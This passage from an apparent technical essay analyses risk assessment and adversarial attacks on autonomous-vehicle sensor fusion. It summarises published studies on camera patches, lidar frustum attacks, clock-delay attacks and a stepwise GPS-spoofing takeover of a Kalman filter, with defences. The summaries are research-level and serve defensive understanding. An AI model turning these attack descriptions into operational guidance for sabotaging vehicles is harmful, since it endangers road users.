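Expressing probabilities in words rather than numbers also causes problems, because people interpret the same words differently. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, describe a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but State Department staff had understood the odds to be much lower. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

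Ezell and colleagues defended the US government's use of event trees to assess the risk of bioterrorism. An event tree divides a possible attack into successive steps and assigns a probability to each. The US National Research Council had objected in 2008, in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, that event trees alone could not adequately model terrorist threats. Ezell and colleagues thought the method could account for terrorists who adapt if analysts estimated the probabilities given the present defences, then estimated them again when the defences changed. They saw "no fundamental difference" between this and the way engineers assess a machine or a natural hazard.

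Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that a terrorist, unlike an earthquake, can respond to a forecast and make it wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and a terrorist who learns of the ranking always picks the middle one, expecting that defenders have prepared for the top two and that the bottom two would fail. The ranking is then wrong because the terrorist has read it.

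In another of their examples, an attacker much like the one who waits for fog watches conditions from day to day and strikes only when the chance of success exceeds some threshold. The "probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs", a standard term in the risk formula, then depends on the attacker's patience as well as on the defence. For the car in the weather table, the probability of a joint miss would be 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ if the attacker struck at random moments and 0.09 if the attacker waited for fog.

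Records of past attacks can mislead too. Brown and Cox give invented data for two kinds of attack, A and B, by two groups of attackers:

| Attackers | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed nearly twice as often with B as with A. A has the higher success rate in the bottom row only because the elite attackers mostly chose it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A, and if this pushes the elite attackers towards B, a larger share of attacks will succeed. Comparisons of published attacks on sensors can mislead in a similar way. Researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows, so a higher success rate against one sensor might reflect the attacker's knowledge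 more than any weakness of that sensor.

Reassessing the probabilities after every change of defence does not remove this difficulty. Brown and Cox point out in their rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), that analysts cannot take into account knowledge that only the attacker has. Ezell and colleagues themselves say it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence and changed their plans, and they suggest presenting the old and new estimates side by side.

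Still, Brown and Cox do not give up probability. They recommend listing all the attack probabilities that are compatible with what the defender knows, and choosing the defence whose worst expected loss is smallest. In one example, an attacker can afford only one of two attacks, A or B, with chances of success of 30 and 60 per cent. Either could kill a million people. The defender can reduce the toll of one attack to 100,000 or the toll of both to 200,000. Their figures imply the following expected deaths, depending on what the attacker can find out beforehand:

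| Defence | Nothing decisive | Whether B would work | Whether each would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against B only | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Concentrating on B is the better choice only if the attacker cannot learn anything decisive. A defender who does not know how much the attacker can learn would divide the effort, accepting twice the expected loss in the first case to avoid the loss of 342,000 in the last.

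Rios and Rios Insua derive the probabilities of attack from a model of the attacker's decisions, so the modelled attacker responds to the defence. But the defender then has to guess the attacker's aims and knowledge, which may be no easier than guessing the probabilities directly.

The two camps disagree less than their tone implies, and the sensor example suggests how to reconcile them. Engineers can measure the chance that a lidar misses a particular object in fog of a particular density, because that chance does not depend on anyone's intentions. But an attacker can change how often a car meets that object in that fog, so past traffic is a poor guide to that frequency. It seems sensible to keep probabilities for θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) but, in a security assessment, to treat P(x) as something the attacker chooses.

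### Assessing defences by class of attack

Littlewood and Strigini's practical proposal fits this division well. Their example is intrusion detection, in which programs watch a computer network for hostile activity. Suppose an owner wants to run two detectors, A and B, and raises an alarm if either reports an attack. Nobody can measure the detectors on every possible attack, but testers can group attacks into classes and estimate how often each detector misses each class. If Q_A,i and Q_B,i are those miss rates for class i, then

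P(both miss) ≤ sum over all i of P(class i) × the smaller of Q_A,i and Q_B,i

The bound uses the smaller of the two detectors' miss rates. It holds however dependent the detectors are, because every attack that gets past both also gets past the better one. The product of the two rates, which is much lower, can replace the smaller rate if the detectors fail independently on any given attack and at least one of them has about the same chance of missing each attack in the class.

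The same method works for a camera and a lidar. These miss rates are again invented:

| Class of attack | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern that misleads camera software | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| False laser signals | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| Object made to escape both sensors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If attackers divided their efforts equally between patterns and laser signals, the camera alone would miss about 40 per cent of the objects and the lidar alone about 36 per cent. Together they would miss at most 1 per cent, even if their failures were not independent, because each sensor performs well under the attack that weakens the other. In the weather table, by contrast, the lidar is never worse than the camera. The bound there is the lidar's own miss rate of four in 1,000, so it does not show that adding the camera helps.

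This also affects which defences to buy. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the two detectors with the best individual records may not form the best pair, since they may miss the same attacks. A mediocre detector that catches the attacks the best one misses can be a more useful addition than the second-best detector.

The weakness of the weighted sum is that its weights depend on the mix of attacks, which, as Littlewood and Strigini mention only in passing, is "under the control of attackers". An attacker who knew the table would make an object that escapes both sensors, and the low figures for the other two classes would no longer matter. Brown and Cox's advice about worst cases suggests judging the system by the highest bound in the last column rather than the average. By that standard, making the lidar more resistant to false signals would achieve little until the developer had dealt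 with the third class.

Attackers can also choose a particular attack within a class. A lidar miss rate of 0.01 for patterned objects might mean that the lidar always misses one design in 100. An attacker who finds that design will use it repeatedly, and if the camera misses it too, the pair will fail far more often than the bound of 0.01. The bound is valid only for the mix of attacks that testers used to measure the rates. Testers therefore have to search each class for its worst attack, not just take a random sample of typical ones.

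Classifying attacks more narrowly helps. Littlewood and Strigini advise including the surroundings, so that the same attack under heavy and light network traffic counts as two. The equivalent for a car would be testing a patterned object separately in fog, low sun and clear air. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2004 that testers of intrusion detectors often published only average results, although one group did report results for eight broad categories.

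### Three ways of making defences different

A designer who knows the weak spots can act on them as well as measure them. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three approaches to diversity by how much the designer knows and the best result possible.

**Separation** means isolating components from shared causes of failure. A car's camera and lidar might have separate power supplies and computers, and Werling and colleagues suggest training the software for different sensors on independent data. At best, separation can be expected to make failures independent.

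Whether placing identical components far apart helps against an attacker depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers of the internet's naming system, which stood at widely scattered sites. A fire at one site would not have threatened the others, and physically attacking them all would have taken nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one. But if all the servers had shared a software defect, an intruder who found it could have entered every server with little extra work. The same applies to two identical cameras at opposite ends of a car's roof. A stone will break only one, but a printed pattern that misleads their common software can defeat both.

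Keeping teams apart can also do harm if it prevents them from sharing corrections. Salako and Strigini report that this was the argument against using diverse application software in the Boeing 777, because strict separation would have hampered communication during development.

Designers who use **forced diversity** assume that some influences will reach every component, so they choose components that those influences affect differently. Low sun reaches both a camera and a lidar, but it may dazzle the camera while the lidar continues to measure distances. Under the Littlewood-Miller formula, such components can fail together less often than independent ones would. The designers may not know which attacks each component will withstand, but they hope that the same attack will not defeat them all.

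**Tailored diversity** uses detailed knowledge of each component's weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of redundant hardware units chosen so that each is most reliable at a different temperature. In a layered defence, each layer should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others.

In the weather table, the dangerous condition is fog, so a third sensor should be good in fog even if its average record is unimpressive. Suppose a radar misses only one pedestrian in 100 there, and that the three sensors' misses are independent within the fog. If the car brakes whenever any sensor reports a pedestrian, the chance that it misses one in fog falls from 0.09 to

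0.3 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0009

If the car follows the majority instead, the chance is about 0.094, slightly worse than without the radar, because the camera and the lidar can outvote it. But if the car brakes on any single report, an attacker who wants it to stop needs to create a ghost in only one sensor.

Tailoring also depends on how well the list of threats was chosen. Possenti and colleagues describe a diagnostic method that treats the radar as a fault-free reference for detecting faults in the camera and lidar. That may be reasonable in bad weather, which radar tolerates well, but an attacker who knows this has good reason to attack the radar first.

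## How many sensors an attacker must deceive

If a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, an attacker may have to deceive anywhere from none to all three of them. The number depends on how the car combines the sensors' outputs and on what the attacker wants. Deceiving a sensor here includes misleading the software that interprets its readings.

### Counting under a fixed rule

Counting is simple when each sensor reports separately whether an object is present and a fixed rule combines the reports. The table gives the number of sensors an attacker must deceive for each goal:

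| Rule | Hide a real object | Invent an object | Stop the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors may report an object | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both of two sensors must agree | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two of three sensors must agree | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two sensors, and the car halts if they disagree | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If the car accepts a report from either sensor, an attacker must deceive both to hide a pedestrian but only one to create a false obstacle. Requiring both sensors to agree reverses these numbers. In the first three rows, the attacker stops the car by creating a false obstacle in its path.

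More generally, suppose a car has n sensors and accepts an object when at least k of them report it. An attacker must then deceive k sensors to make the car accept a nonexistent object, or n − k + 1 to hide a real one. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so changing k makes one attack harder and the other easier by the same amount. Only adding sensors raises the total.

These counts assume that the sensors left alone are working and would have detected the object, but often they would not have. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector over 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Both detectors found 37.8 per cent of the objects, only the camera detector found 8.6 per cent, only the lidar detector found 22.4 per cent, and neither found the remaining 31.2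 per cent.

Of the objects that at least one sensor detected, 45 per cent were detected by only one, and for pedestrians the share was 55 per cent. An attacker could hide these objects by deceiving one sensor, even if the system accepts a report from either. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because many of the objects were far away and tracking software can bridge a missed frame. Within ten metres the share was 25 per cent. If the two detectors had missed objects independently, both would have missed about 21 per cent of them, but both actually missed 31 per cent. Distance probably explains part of the difference, since distant objects are hard for both to detect.

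### Deception and disruption

A car that halts whenever its two sensors disagree is hard to deceive, because the attacker has to make both report the same false information. But the attacker can easily stop the car by sending a false signal to either sensor, which makes them disagree. In the computer security terms that Xiao and colleagues borrow, the rule protects integrity (the measurements are correct) but sacrifices availability (the system keeps working).

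Stopping is a good response where it is safe. A delivery robot on a pavement or a taxi moving slowly through a car park can halt and wait for help, and the attacker causes only a nuisance. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and on a motorway, in a tunnel or on a railway crossing, stopping may itself cause an accident. The attacker may also want the vehicle to stop, for instance to rob the passengers or to take a whole fleet out of service.

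Speed matters because it determines how hard the car must brake. To stop from speed v within distance d, a car needs a constant deceleration of v²/2d. If the sensors disagree about an object 40 metres ahead, a car at 50 km/h can stop with about 2.4 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle. At 100 km/h it needs 9.6, about the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road, and a driver close behind may not react in time. (Both figures leave out the computer's own reaction time.)

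Waiting to see whether the disagreement lasts is risky, because the object may be a real pedestrian and a car at 100 km/h covers nearly 14 metres in half a second. Slowing down early in doubtful conditions seems a better compromise, since halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. An attacker can still slow the car by deceiving one sensor, but is less likely to cause an emergency stop.

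A ghost can cause hard braking without appearing directly in front of the car. Zhang and colleagues think it is difficult to create a ghost within five metres of a modern lidar. They consider a moving ghost at medium range more feasible, because prediction software may predict that it will enter the car's path. They also describe research in which objects at selected locations made planning software brake or detour more cautiously than necessary. Anyone can also stop a car without deceiving its sensors by putting a real obstacle in front of it.

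Protection against ghosts can also make it easier to hide real objects. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) examined CARLO, a defence that makes ghosts harder to create nearby. It rejects a detected object if too many lidar points appear to lie behind it, since a solid object should block the laser. When the researchers simulated false points behind real vehicles, CARLO rejected the vehicles in more than 40 per cent of cases at 50 metres.

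### Why learned fusion has no fixed count

In many recent fusion systems, one neural network converts the camera images and the lidar points into lists of numbers, called features, and combines them with weights learned in training. These systems therefore have no separate reports to count. Cao and colleagues object that the weights are "neither characterized nor auditable", so a developer cannot look up how much the result at a given place depends on each sensor.

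A much simplified example shows what can go wrong. Let the camera feature C and the lidar feature L each be 1 when an object is present and 0 when it is not, and let the network report an object when

0.2 × C + 0.8 × L > 0.5

The lidar reading alone determines the result in every case. If the lidar misses an object, the score is at most 0.2 and the system doesn't report the object. The score is at least 0.8 when the lidar registers an object that isn't there, so the system reports a ghost. An attacker needs one deception to hide an object and one to create a ghost, for a total of two. Any of the simple voting rules for two sensors would give a total of three.

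The camera cannot change the outcome as long as C stays between 0 and 1, but features inside a network are not confined to that range. If an attacker finds a pattern that drives C to −3, a real object scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the car misses it even though the lidar detected it. A sensor with a small weight in ordinary driving can therefore decide the result under attack.

Real networks are far more complicated, but several depend heavily on one sensor. According to *LiteFusion* (2025), the detection score of BEVFusion, a widely used camera-lidar network, falls from 71.4 to 7.1 per cent when the lidar points are missing, well below the scores of camera-only detectors. The cameras still supply complete images, but the network cannot make good use of them without lidar. A car that detected the loss could switch to a camera-only network, if its developer had provided one.

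Training appears to contribute to this dependence. In *UBD-Bench*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) froze the camera parts of ten fusion models and trained a new output stage on each. They did the same with camera parts trained without lidar. In all ten comparisons, the camera part from the fusion model did worse. The largest drop was in CMT, an object detector, where the score fell from 36.4 to 10.5 out of 100. CMT's lidar part scored about the same whether trained alone (61.6) or jointly (61.9). Presumably the network learns less from images, which are harder to use, when the lidar already provides most of the answer. The study did not involve attacks, but it suggests that a camera in such a system may offer much less backup than the same camera with separately trained software.

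Which sensor matters most also depends on the task. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, left the sensor data unchanged but delayed one stream, so that the network combined readings from different moments. Delaying the lidar by one frame reduced the car-detection score of one network, MVXNet, from 84.1 to 9.7, and that of another, BEVFusion, from 88.8 to 30.5. Delaying the camera had almost no effect on MVXNet and lowered BEVFusion's score by about 7 per cent. But the camera mattered more in a network that tracks objects over time, where a three-frame camera delay cut tracking accuracy for cars by 73 per cent.

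Some of the loss in detection comes from boxes drawn where the objects used to be, so the cars may still have appeared in the output. Even so, the attack caused collisions and needless braking in a driving simulator. The attack requires access to the vehicle's internal network, which a stranger at the roadside would not normally have.

Dominance can even change during a drive, and this does not require a neural network. Vehicles commonly estimate their position by giving more weight to the more certain measurements. In the simplest case, with a satellite position of standard error σ_S and a lidar position of standard error σ_L, the satellite reading gets the weight

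(1/σ_S²) / (1/σ_S² + 1/σ_L²)

If the satellite error is 1 metre and the lidar error is 0.1 metres, this weight is about 0.01, and a false satellite signal that is off by 2 metres moves the estimate by 2 centimetres. If the lidar error grows to 3 metres, as it might on a featureless stretch of road, the weight rises to 0.9 and the same false signal moves the estimate by 1.8 metres, which could put the car across a lane marking. Xiao and colleagues describe an attack by Shen and colleagues that uses this principle to take over the position estimate when the lidar and the inertial sensors are both uncertain, so here too an attacker can gain by waiting for the right conditions.

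### Attacks through the camera alone

*Sensor Adversarial Traits* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2021) was an early demonstration that a weaker sensor can override a dominant one. The researchers tested AVOD, a camera-lidar network, on KITTI, an older set of driving recordings. AVOD relies mainly on lidar, and when given images and lidar data from different scenes, it still correctly located 91 per cent of the objects in the lidar data. Yet by altering only the image, the researchers hid vehicles from the network in 94 per cent of attempts and made it detect nonexistent ones in 89 per cent.

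Park and colleagues had full knowledge of the network and changed the pixels digitally, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a car on the road. A harder test used the same printed-style patch for every vehicle and succeeded 64 per cent of the time. Random noise in the same place never succeeded, so AVOD could tolerate an accidental blemish on the image far better than a pattern designed to mislead it.

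In *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2023), Cheng, Choi and colleagues extended this to six newer camera-lidar networks, tested on nuScenes. A patch attached to a target object cut the networks' average confidence in that object from 0.73 to 0.16, with the lidar data untouched. Patches on the road surface cut the detection score of one version of BEVFusion from 0.82 to 0.35 and that of another from 0.89 to 0.55, but had almost no effect on the other four networks. Cheng and colleagues also photographed printed patches outdoors and combined the photographs with recorded lidar data. Average confidence in pedestrians fell from 0.67 to 0.22.

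A test from November 2026 shows how much the deciding sensor can vary. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, designed traffic cones with misleading colours and shapes and inserted them digitally into nuScenes recordings. Each cone was tailored to one network. To find out which sensor mattered, they then replaced the normal cone with the altered one in the camera data only, in the lidar data only, or in both. These are the networks' average confidence scores for the cone, where Cui and colleagues treat anything below 0.3 as a miss:

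| Altered data | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Camera only | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Lidar only | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Changing the camera data was enough to make the cone practically disappear for DeepInteraction, while the lidar data mattered more for BEVFusion. Two cars with identical sensors could therefore require different attacks if they run different software.

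The table may understate what an attack on one sensor can do, because Cui and colleagues did not redesign the cone for each single-sensor test. Cheng and colleagues designed their patches for the camera alone and reduced one BEVFusion version's confidence in a target object from 0.71 to 0.22. The two studies used different objects and permitted different changes, so their results are not directly comparable. But they make it doubtful that the number of sensors an attacker must deceive is fixed, even for a single network.

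### Attacks that fusion stops

Fusion stops some attacks, particularly those designed without it in mind. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their survey that it is a serious obstacle to single-sensor attacks, since a camera may still detect an object that has disappeared from the lidar data. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion, but Khan and colleagues criticise them for trusting it without verification. The best way to check whether fusion stops an attack is to run the same attack with and without it.

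Hallyburton and colleagues did so for false lidar points. They simulated a simple attack that places a false object near the car without tampering with the camera or considering what it shows. The attack often succeeded against three lidar-only detectors, but it generally succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time against three of the four camera-lidar networks. The fourth network, EPNET, remained vulnerable, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack. Adding camera data therefore made a very large difference for this kind of attack.

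The protection largely disappeared when Hallyburton and colleagues designed their attack to account for the camera. A single camera image shows the direction of an object but does not measure its distance. They therefore placed the false points in line with a real vehicle, at a different distance. The camera detected a vehicle in that direction, and the fusion software matched it with the false points. All eight systems they examined, five of which combined camera and lidar, were vulnerable to this "frustum attack", named after the pyramid-shaped region of space that a box in the image covers.

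For nearly every vehicle 15 to 40 metres away, at least one of many simulated attempts to add false points produced a ghost, so a single attempt on the road would succeed less often. Hallyburton and colleagues showed with real equipment that they could control the distance of the false points, but they did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the spoofer and the target vehicle moving.

Cheng and colleagues provide a second comparison, between different networks. Patches designed separately for each network and placed on target objects reduced confidence by 90 per cent in a camera-only detector and by an average of 79 per cent in the six fusion networks, so lidar helped only a little. With patches on the road, the camera-only detector scored 0.51, almost the same as before, while the worse-affected BEVFusion version dropped to 0.35. An attacker could thus make a system with more sensors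 perform worse than one with cameras alone. The networks also differ in other ways, so lidar may not be the cause of the worse result.

The frustum attack suggests counting only the sensors that independently measure the fact the attacker wants to falsify and whose measurements of it the software uses, rather than every sensor on the roof. A camera, a lidar and a radar can all detect a vehicle ahead, but only the lidar and the radar measure its distance directly. In a car without radar, an attacker who wants to falsify the distance may therefore need to deceive only the lidar. The camera is the only one of the three sensors relevant to an attacker who wants the car to run a red light.

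## How one attack can defeat different sensors together

An attacker can sometimes deceive two or three sensors with a single attack. A camera, a lidar and a radar work on different principles, but they all observe the same objects. The car's computer also uses the same clock to match their readings, the same position estimate to correct them and the same tracking software to process the results. An attacker who can influence the objects or any of these shared parts of the system may defeat several sensors at once. An attacker can also wait until the sensors are already performing badly.

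### One object, several sensors

Before 2021, researchers mostly attacked the camera or the lidar alone. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked both together by changing an object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the returning laser pulses. They could not simply combine the known attacks. A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly affects lidar points, and nobody had shown that laser pulses aimed at a lidar could also mislead camera software. Two separate attacks would also have to succeed at the same moment.

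The attack started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated the image and the point cloud it would produce. An optimisation program then altered the shape by a few centimetres, step by step, until neither the camera software nor the lidar software detected it. This method requires white-box knowledge of both programs, meaning knowledge of how they work internally. An attacker might get that knowledge by buying or renting the same model of car, or by choosing a car that runs open-source software.

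Cao and colleagues tested detectors from two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo. They counted an attack as successful only if both detectors in a pair missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have detected it. In 100 scenes from the KITTI recordings, the detectors found every normal cone and bench and missed every altered one. For a toy car, the attack succeeded 91 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of detectors.

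Random changes of about the same size hid the cone in only 8 per cent of scenes. Ordinary wear and tear is therefore unlikely to produce such an object, and a developer who tested the car with dented cones would get little warning of the attack. The attacker also doesn't need perfect knowledge of the detectors, since toy cars designed against one pair went undetected by the other pairs about 75 per cent of the time.

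All these objects existed only in software, and the physical tests were more limited. On a real road, software using a car-mounted lidar detected an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and a printed, altered cube in 1 of 108. The team then lost access to the car, so it tested camera and lidar together on a miniature road in the laboratory. The detectors found an ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions and missed an altered one at 18 of 20.

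In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal cone in all 100. The runs used the same cone, road and software, so they are closer to one repeated result than to 100 separate ones. Cao and colleagues did not test the attack on a complete self-driving car, and they left out radar and networks that learn how to combine sensors. The misleading cones that Cui and colleagues tested in 2026 worked against learned fusion, but only in recorded data.

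Adding radar seems an obvious way to make it harder for one attack to defeat every sensor. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested radar against an older attack that uses an object on a vehicle's roof to hide the vehicle from camera and lidar. In 100 KITTI scenes with simulated radar, the camera software detected only 1 per cent of the vehicles and the lidar software 51 per cent, but the radar detected them all, so a car that accepts a report from any one sensor would have detected every vehicle.

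Zhu and colleagues then designed a type of object that affects all three sensors. A coloured pattern misleads the camera software. A smooth metal surface reflects radar waves away from the receiver, so the echo from the vehicle behind it falls below the detection threshold. The object's position changes the lidar points and so misleads the lidar software. Lowering the radar threshold would be a poor remedy, because the car would brake for echoes from trees and lamp posts.

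For the main experiment, the researchers drove a real test car towards another car, from 30 metres away to 5, while drones held two small objects in place. The table gives the share of frames in which each sensor's software detected the car ahead:

| | Lidar | Camera | Radar | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (343 frames) | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Attack (351 frames) | 4% | 7% | 0% | 10% |

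If the three sensors had missed the car independently during the attack, all would have missed it in 0.96 × 0.93 × 1.00 = 89 per cent of frames, close to the measured 90 per cent. The attack made each sensor so likely to fail that it evidently did not need to link their failures. Even independent failures would nearly always have coincided, as with the invented object that each sensor misses nine times in ten. This is only a rough check, because successive frames are not separate trials and all the detections came from the last 15 metres.

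Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the software and a place chosen in advance, and they tested only two scenes with the drones. In the KITTI scenes, their method hid the vehicle 94 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent when they chose the objects' positions at random. In 2026, Khan and colleagues still list limited real-world testing among the field's main gaps, and these two studies, probably the best known of their kind, also had little of it.

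Zhu and colleagues retrained the software to depend less on the vulnerable positions, which cut the attack's success rate from 94 to 50 per cent with no loss of detection in normal conditions. The best defence that Cao and colleagues tried against their own attack, smoothing the sensor data, cut its success rate to 66 per cent. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew of the smoothing could probably do better. They also suggest adding cameras or lidars at other points on the car, so that an object would have to deceive the sensors from several angles at once, but they did not test this.

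A radar gave complete protection against an attack designed without it, but very little against one designed to account for it. The attacker still had to find a third effect and fit it into the same object.

### A shared clock

Cameras typically take 30 to 60 images a second and lidars 10 to 20 scans, so the fusion program has to decide which image belongs with which scan before it can combine them. A common rule pairs the readings with the closest timestamps if the difference is small enough, without comparing what the readings show. An attacker who can alter timestamps can therefore get an old lidar scan paired with a current image, although both are genuine.

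The earlier figures from Shahriar and colleagues were for delays to one sensor. Delaying both did more damage to BEVFusion. Its score for detecting cars fell from 88.8 to 9.6 when both sensors were one frame late, compared with 30.5 when only the lidar was. (A frame in these recordings lasts longer than it would in many working cars, so the losses on the road may be smaller.)

The tracking network's accuracy, by contrast, fell by only 1.4 per cent when both sensors were late by the same five frames, but by about 60 per cent when the delays varied at random. A uniform delay leaves the sensors' data consistent with each other but out of date. At ten frames a second, a five-frame delay is half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. A defence that checks only whether sensors disagree could miss this delay.

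The attacker needs both access to the car's internal network and detailed knowledge of it. Shahriar and colleagues did not try the attack on a physical vehicle. The weakness they found is in the usual protocol for synchronising the car's clocks, which has no built-in authentication, so a device on the network can pose as the master clock. They recommend cryptographically signed timestamps and several sources of time, such as satellite signals and a local clock, so that one false source would not match the others.

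The researchers also trained a program to detect when camera and lidar data no longer match. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 against constant delays. It scored 0.88 to 0.92 against random delays, which look more like ordinary timing errors.

### A shared position estimate

A lidar takes time to scan its surroundings. If it completes 20 sweeps a second on a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the car moves 1.5 metres during each sweep. Software corrects every point for this movement, using a record of where the car was when the lidar measured it. That record often relies partly on satellite positioning, so a false satellite signal can distort the corrected lidar data even when the lidar is working properly.

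Li, Wen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* that small errors in a car's estimated path can distort its lidar data enough to make detection software fail. They took recorded lidar data, reconstructed the points as they were before correction for the car's motion, and calculated which path errors would cause a failure. In one example, the software missed eight of 11 vehicles. Errors calculated against one detector also worked against others. The researchers expected a car to notice position errors of several metres, but thought errors of tens of centimetres might go unnoticed.

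A false satellite signal probably could not produce the necessary errors on the road. The correction uses only the car's movement during the sweep, so a constant position error does no harm. The error has to change within a twentieth of a second. If it grows by 30 centimetres in that time, the car's apparent speed is wrong by 6 metres per second, and data from the wheels and inertial sensors should contradict it. Li and colleagues point out that the attack remains possible as long as satellite data contribute to the record at all, but it would be much harder if they contributed only a little.

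Separation should also be fairly easy to restore. For a single sweep, the car needs only its own speed and rotation, which it can measure without satellites. The acceleration error that put an inertial position estimate off by 18 metres after a minute would put it off by about a hundredth of a millimetre after a twentieth of a second. But developers would have to keep satellite corrections out of the inertial data. Li and colleagues cite work in which false satellite signals also upset the calibration of a vehicle's rotation sensors, because the software used the satellite signals to correct those sensors.

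### Waiting for a weak moment

Satellite positions matter more for locating the car on the road. Many cars combine them with inertial sensors and with lidar scans matched to a stored map. This combination usually resists false satellite signals. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) examined Apollo's positioning software to find out when it does not.

That software uses a Kalman filter, a method that keeps a running estimate of the position together with a measure of how uncertain it is. The filter first moves the estimate forward using the inertial sensors. When a satellite or lidar position arrives, it shifts the estimate towards it, using the weighting by certainty described earlier. For a position along one line, if P is the variance of the estimate and R the variance of the new reading, the shift is

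P / (P + R) × (new reading − estimate)

A second rule guards against freak readings. The filter treats a reading as an outlier, and rejects it or limits its influence, if

(new reading − estimate)² / (P + R) > 3.84

If the filter simply rejects outliers, these two rules limit how far one false position can push the estimate:

largest push = 1.96 × P / √(P + R)

Suppose the satellite reading has a standard error of 10 centimetres. An attacker can push the estimate by at most about 4 centimetres if the estimate's standard error is 5 centimetres, and by about 96 centimetres if it is 50. A tenfold increase in uncertainty lets the attacker push the estimate about 22 times as far, because the filter gives the false reading more weight and also accepts a more extreme one.

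An attack can then take over the estimate as follows:

1. While the estimate is confident, a false satellite position moves it only a few centimetres. Apollo receives five lidar positions for every satellite position, and these soon undo the error.
2. Noise or a poor match with the map makes the lidar position uncertain. The filter becomes less confident and gives the satellite readings more weight.
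3. The false positions now move the estimate faster than the lidar can correct it.
4. The estimate ends up so far from the truth that the correct lidar position fails the outlier test, and the filter rejects it.
5. Only the false satellite positions remain to correct the estimate, and the attacker can increase the error almost at will. The car steers to correct a deviation that does not exist and leaves its lane on the opposite side.

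As in the Airbus accident near Perpignan, a rule meant to exclude a faulty sensor excludes the working one.

Shen and colleagues first searched exhaustively for the most damaging false positions in each ten-second stretch of a real four-minute drive. In 71 per cent of the stretches, even these moved the position estimate by less than 50 centimetres, too little to take the car off the road. But in 14 per cent they moved it by more than 2 metres. In an artificial recording without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 centimetres. Sensor fusion was therefore a strong defence most of the time, and ordinary sensor noise made the large errors possible.

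An attacker outside the car cannot read the filter's uncertainty but can test for it. In the attack that Shen and colleagues designed, a following vehicle sends slightly false positions and watches whether the car drifts within its lane. If it does, the filter is probably in a weak period, and the attacker quickly increases the error. The following success rates are for the same four-minute recording, with up to two minutes for each attempt:

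| Attack | Car leaves the road | Car enters the opposite lane |
|---|---|---|
| Test for weakness, then increase the error | 98% | 97% |
| Small constant error only | 14% | 7% |
| Increasing error from the start | 10% | 5% |
| Random errors | 4% | 0.2% |

The attacker's equipment is the same in every row. Timing made most of the difference.

Over six recordings, the full attack succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time at making the vehicle leave the road and 91 per cent at making it enter the opposite lane. These figures use the settings that worked best for each recording, which an attacker would not know. With settings worked out in advance, the rates were 84 and 81 per cent.

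These results all come from recorded data. Shen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful when the software's position error was large enough, and they assumed that the attacker could track the car accurately and control what its receiver calculated. Other choices made the attack harder. For five of the recordings they had no lidar map, so they gave the filter perfect lidar positions, and they chose local drives on which the filter was most confident. The evidence that the filter has this weakness is therefore strong, but the success rates are a much less certain guide to what would happen on a road.

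An independent measurement of the car's position in its lane would restore separation. In the design Shen and colleagues describe, the perception software looks for obstacles and leaves lane position entirely to the localisation software, so a camera with a perfect view of the lane markings would not prevent the drift. Checking the localisation software's estimate against the lane markings seems an obvious improvement. The car could also slow down when its position becomes uncertain, instead of relying on whichever source still reports confidence.

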